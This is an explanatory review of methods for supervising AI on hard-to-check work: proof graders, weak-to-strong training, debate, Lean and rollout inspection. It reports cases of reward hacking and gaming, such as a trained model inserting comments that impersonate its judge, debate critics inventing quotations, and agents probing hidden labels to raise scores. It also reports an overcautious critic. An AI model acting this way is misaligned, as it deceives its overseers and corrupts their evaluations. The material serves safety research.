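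The grader's training data is a weaker point. In the last two rounds, an automatic procedure replaced the experts. It sampled many analyses of each proof and labelled the proof correct if none of them found a genuine flaw. If each analysis had a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a particular flaw, all 64 analyses would miss it 94% of the time. A later grader would then receive no reward for finding the flaw and scoring the proof 0, but the full reward for missing it. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts, but this check can't reveal flaws that the experts also miss.

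Other ways of teaching critics have also had limited success. *Critique-RL* (2025) describes preliminary experiments that rewarded a critic according to how another model's answers changed after its feedback. The critic became too cautious, encouraged the other model to keep its answers, and did not get much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *VeriPhy* (2026) gave a critic written lessons from past mistakes instead of training it with RLVR. The critic found 375 of 502 physical errors in video clips with 8 lessons and the same number with 33. With more lessons, it made more claims per clip and found some new errors, but it missed an equal number that it had caught before.

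A judge that scores each step can provide a signal even when every final answer is wrong. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tested a reward of this kind that never used the answer key. It worked as well as the key on the full MATH training set, but less well on the 1,758 problems that the starting model mostly failed.

### How good are current graders?

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 888 AI-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. The researchers favoured proofs on which repeated automatic checks disagreed, so the set was harder to grade than a random sample. The last column counts a rejection only if the model also gave a sound explanation.

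| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected with a sound explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

Newer models may do better, but even a fairly accurate grader becomes unreliable when correct proofs are rare. At GPT-5.5's error rates, if half of all proofs are valid, about 75% of the accepted ones are valid. If only 1% are valid, that figure falls to 3%. A grader that is useful on moderately hard problems can therefore be nearly useless on very hard ones.

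Kong and colleagues also trained a grader with GRPO, using about 2,000 expert annotations and a reward for matching the experts' analysis. The grader checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes all eight checks. On held-out proofs, it clearly outperformed GPT-5.5. Repetition helps most with flaws that the grader often detects. Eight independent checks catch a flaw 99.6% of the time if each has a 50% chance of detecting it, but only 0.8% of the time if each has a 0.1% chance.

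Training against a grader would also encourage proofs with errors the grader misses. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a way to generate deceptive proofs for testing graders. According to the paper, proof checking still relies mainly on experts.

### Training on easier tasks

If people can't judge the hardest work, they could train the model on easier tasks and hope the skill transfers. This sometimes happens, as when learning to multiply shorter numbers prepared a model to multiply longer ones, but it is not dependable.

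*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted questions from six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty, based on how well other models answered them. Training on one level helped less on levels further from it, whether easier or harder. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning on the two hardest of five levels did better at every level than models trained on easier problems. Skills therefore seem to transfer more readily from hard problems to easy ones, but supervising work that is too hard to reward reliably depends on transfer from easy problems to hard ones. Qu and colleagues likewise found that adding easier problems reduced how many hard ones a model eventually solved.

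These experiments could measure transfer because the hard problems had known answers. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can directly test transfer to a task that nobody can grade. For example, developers might train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will learn to design better ones. If the existing tests measure honesty badly, accurate predictions don't show that the model can design better tests. As a partial solution, the researchers suggest using tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't, or research problems whose solutions appeared after the model's training data ended.

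### Weak supervisors and strong models

A weaker supervisor can also label the hard tasks directly, even if some labels are wrong. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the usual assumption that the stronger model already represents the task well and the supervisor only has to bring out what the model knows. This approach resembles sharpening and helps little if the stronger model lacks the ability.

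Researchers measure success by the "performance gap recovered":

(trained student − weak teacher) / (student trained on true labels − weak teacher)

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied how to train a student model on labels from a weaker teacher. They measured how much of the gap between the teacher's score and the score the student would reach with true labels could be recovered. Two of them spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of chat preferences, and the best result was 0.23 of the gap. For example, if the teacher scored 60% and true labels would bring the student to 80%, the student would score 64.6%. Nine Claude agents then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 0.97 of the gap.

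The figure probably overstates how well the methods work elsewhere, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked and keep whatever scored best. Some also worked out hidden labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The best method transferred to new mathematics and programming datasets. But when the researchers tried another successful method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it gained only 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

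Weak supervision can also do harm when the new tasks differ from those the supervisor learned on. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found that the strong model often performed worse than its weak supervisors under these conditions. Their method learns which of several supervisors to rely on, and it beat the alternatives by more than 30% on unfamiliar tasks. People may not know in advance whether weak supervision will help.

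### Splitting work into parts people can check

A long argument is easier to check if each part can stand on its own. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a language model rewrite a proof as short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. The model checks each module, assuming the modules it relies on are correct, then combines the results. On competition problems, this method found about 90% of the incorrect steps, about as many as checking the whole proof at once, but with fewer false alarms. On 100 research papers containing 109 errors that their authors later corrected, it found substantially more errors than checking each paper as a whole.

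Splitting up work suits mathematics because a proof is correct if every step follows. Evidence about safety is harder to combine. Suppose ten studies each have a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 1 in 10 billion. If all ten depend on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong could be 10%. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods of splitting up work don't handle such correlations well, and that some of the parts still require difficult judgements.

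Formal languages such as Lean remove human judgement from checking a proof. If Lean accepts a proof, the stated theorem follows, even when the proof is far too hard for Lean's users to evaluate. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended, and the model still has to find a proof before RLVR can reward it.

Translating ordinary proofs into Lean introduces errors too. *LeanSide* (2026) evaluates a system that does this translation. The system rarely passed a faulty proof, but it marked 11 of 56 correct proofs as containing an error. For RLVR, rejecting correct work is usually safer than accepting faulty work, but it is harmful when correct work is already rare.

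Lean can also help train graders that read ordinary language. *LeanPRM* (2026) used it to label the steps of 10,634 written proofs. Graders trained on these labels beat graders trained on a well-known set of human labels on four of five benchmarks. However, the faulty proofs all came from Claude's own mistakes, so the graders may not learn to catch other kinds of errors.

Many tasks allow only partial checks. A program that fails a unit test is wrong, but one that passes may still contain errors. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calls such checks one-sided. They can rule out many bad answers on a hard task without identifying a good one.

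### Debate

In debate, one model argues for an answer, another argues against it, and a weaker judge decides who is right. The idea dates from 2018, but researchers have only recently used it to train highly capable models. Debate could help if the judge can easily see a flaw once a model points it out.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and its accuracy fell while its reward rose. In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticise its own solutions. Its reward as solver was the share of eight judge votes in the solver's favour, and its reward as critic was the remaining share.

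Debate kept the judge reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the true answers. The gain is small, but the stability matters more because a developer without true answers can't tell when to stop training.

The critic also learned to manipulate the judge. In early experiments, it won almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers limited its critiques to 150 words. With a weaker judge, it invented quotations and errors. When the researchers instead rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict, it improved only slowly. Debate still depends on the critic finding real flaws, and if it rarely does, bluffing may be an easier way to earn the reward.

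Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, without training the models. Debate improved the judge's verdicts for three of five pairs of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, so further rounds of argument may be unnecessary when the aim is only to grade an answer.

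Results with human judges are mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar technologies. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while questioning a single AI adviser did not help. Even with debate, accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A weighted vote across several people raised it to 65.3%.

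Rhetorical tricks can also sway human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. Adding jargon, extra length, fallacies or a misleading emphasis on early information moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side using the trick, whether or not that side was right. The researchers kept only debates in which the trick changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so the effect might be smaller in an average debate. However, a debater trained to win would also search for tricks that work.

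*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) proposes theoretical alternatives to debate in which a weak verifier checks a stronger system's computation. The verifier must be able to describe the computation, even if it can't carry it out. The paper leaves open what to do when nobody can describe how to perform the task, as is often the case in original research.

### Will checkable skills pull ahead?

If RLVR works best where checking is reliable, AI may improve faster at building more capable systems than at judging whether they are safe. Capabilities researchers can often tell fairly quickly whether an idea worked by looking at a number, such as a benchmark score. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the UK institute's alignment team, argues that safety researchers may have no equivalent measure. The most direct test would be to deploy a dangerous system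 and see what happens, and safer tests may not measure what matters.

Bowkis and colleagues add that training models to satisfy human reviewers would leave the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice. In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose such errors. But an overconfident safety assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

The best answer is that many safety problems can be turned into measurable ones. Weak-to-strong supervision is an example, and Wen and colleagues argue that a general solution to it would help with problems that have no clear score. They expect people's main work to shift to designing good tests. Their agents gamed the tests in ways none of the researchers had predicted, so people would still need to use judgement. The researchers also expect that training only on outcomes will eventually produce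 ideas that people find hard to verify.

Another reply, from Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is that poor evaluation also holds back capabilities research and other valuable work, so companies have strong reasons to improve it. He cautions that mistakes in that other work may matter less, and that better methods may arrive too late for safety research. The argument for a gap between safety and other research is therefore strongest for judgements about future systems that nobody can safely test, and much weaker for safety work with a measurable result.

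### Does the limit on learning make AI easier to supervise?

The limits of RLVR could help developers catch unwanted behaviour early. The reward can directly reinforce only behaviour that appears in a rollout, and developers can save and inspect every rollout. A behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per rollout should appear about 50 times in 500,000 rollouts, perhaps long before it becomes common. Developers who spot it could then change the reward or stop training.

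Finding a rare behaviour can require searching many rollouts. Sun and colleagues' model solved fewer than 1% of its factory puzzles for hundreds of training steps, then quickly reached nearly 100%. If a behaviour appears in 0.1% of rollouts, a person who reads 50 of them has only about a 5% chance of seeing it. Abilities can also transfer from other tasks, so the relevant behaviour may not appear where developers are looking.

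The more serious worry is that people may not recognise misbehaviour when they see it. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that the misbehaving models encountered so far are the easy case, because people could readily verify the misbehaviour. Suppose a model fools its judge with an argument once in 100 attempts, and a critic detects the trick once in 1,000. If each trains on groups of 16 attempts, about 15% of the model's groups will contain a success, but only 1.6% of the critic's will. The model would then get a learning signal about nine times as often as the critic.

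Inspection is therefore more reassuring for behaviour people can recognise, such as a working cyberattack, than for subtle errors in research. Developers can measure part of this weakness by planting errors. Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team use an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team, also with AI help, try to find them. If reviewers miss all of 100 independent errors of one kind, their detection rate for that kind is probably below 3%. They may do even worse on errors produced by training, because people can only plant kinds of errors they already know.
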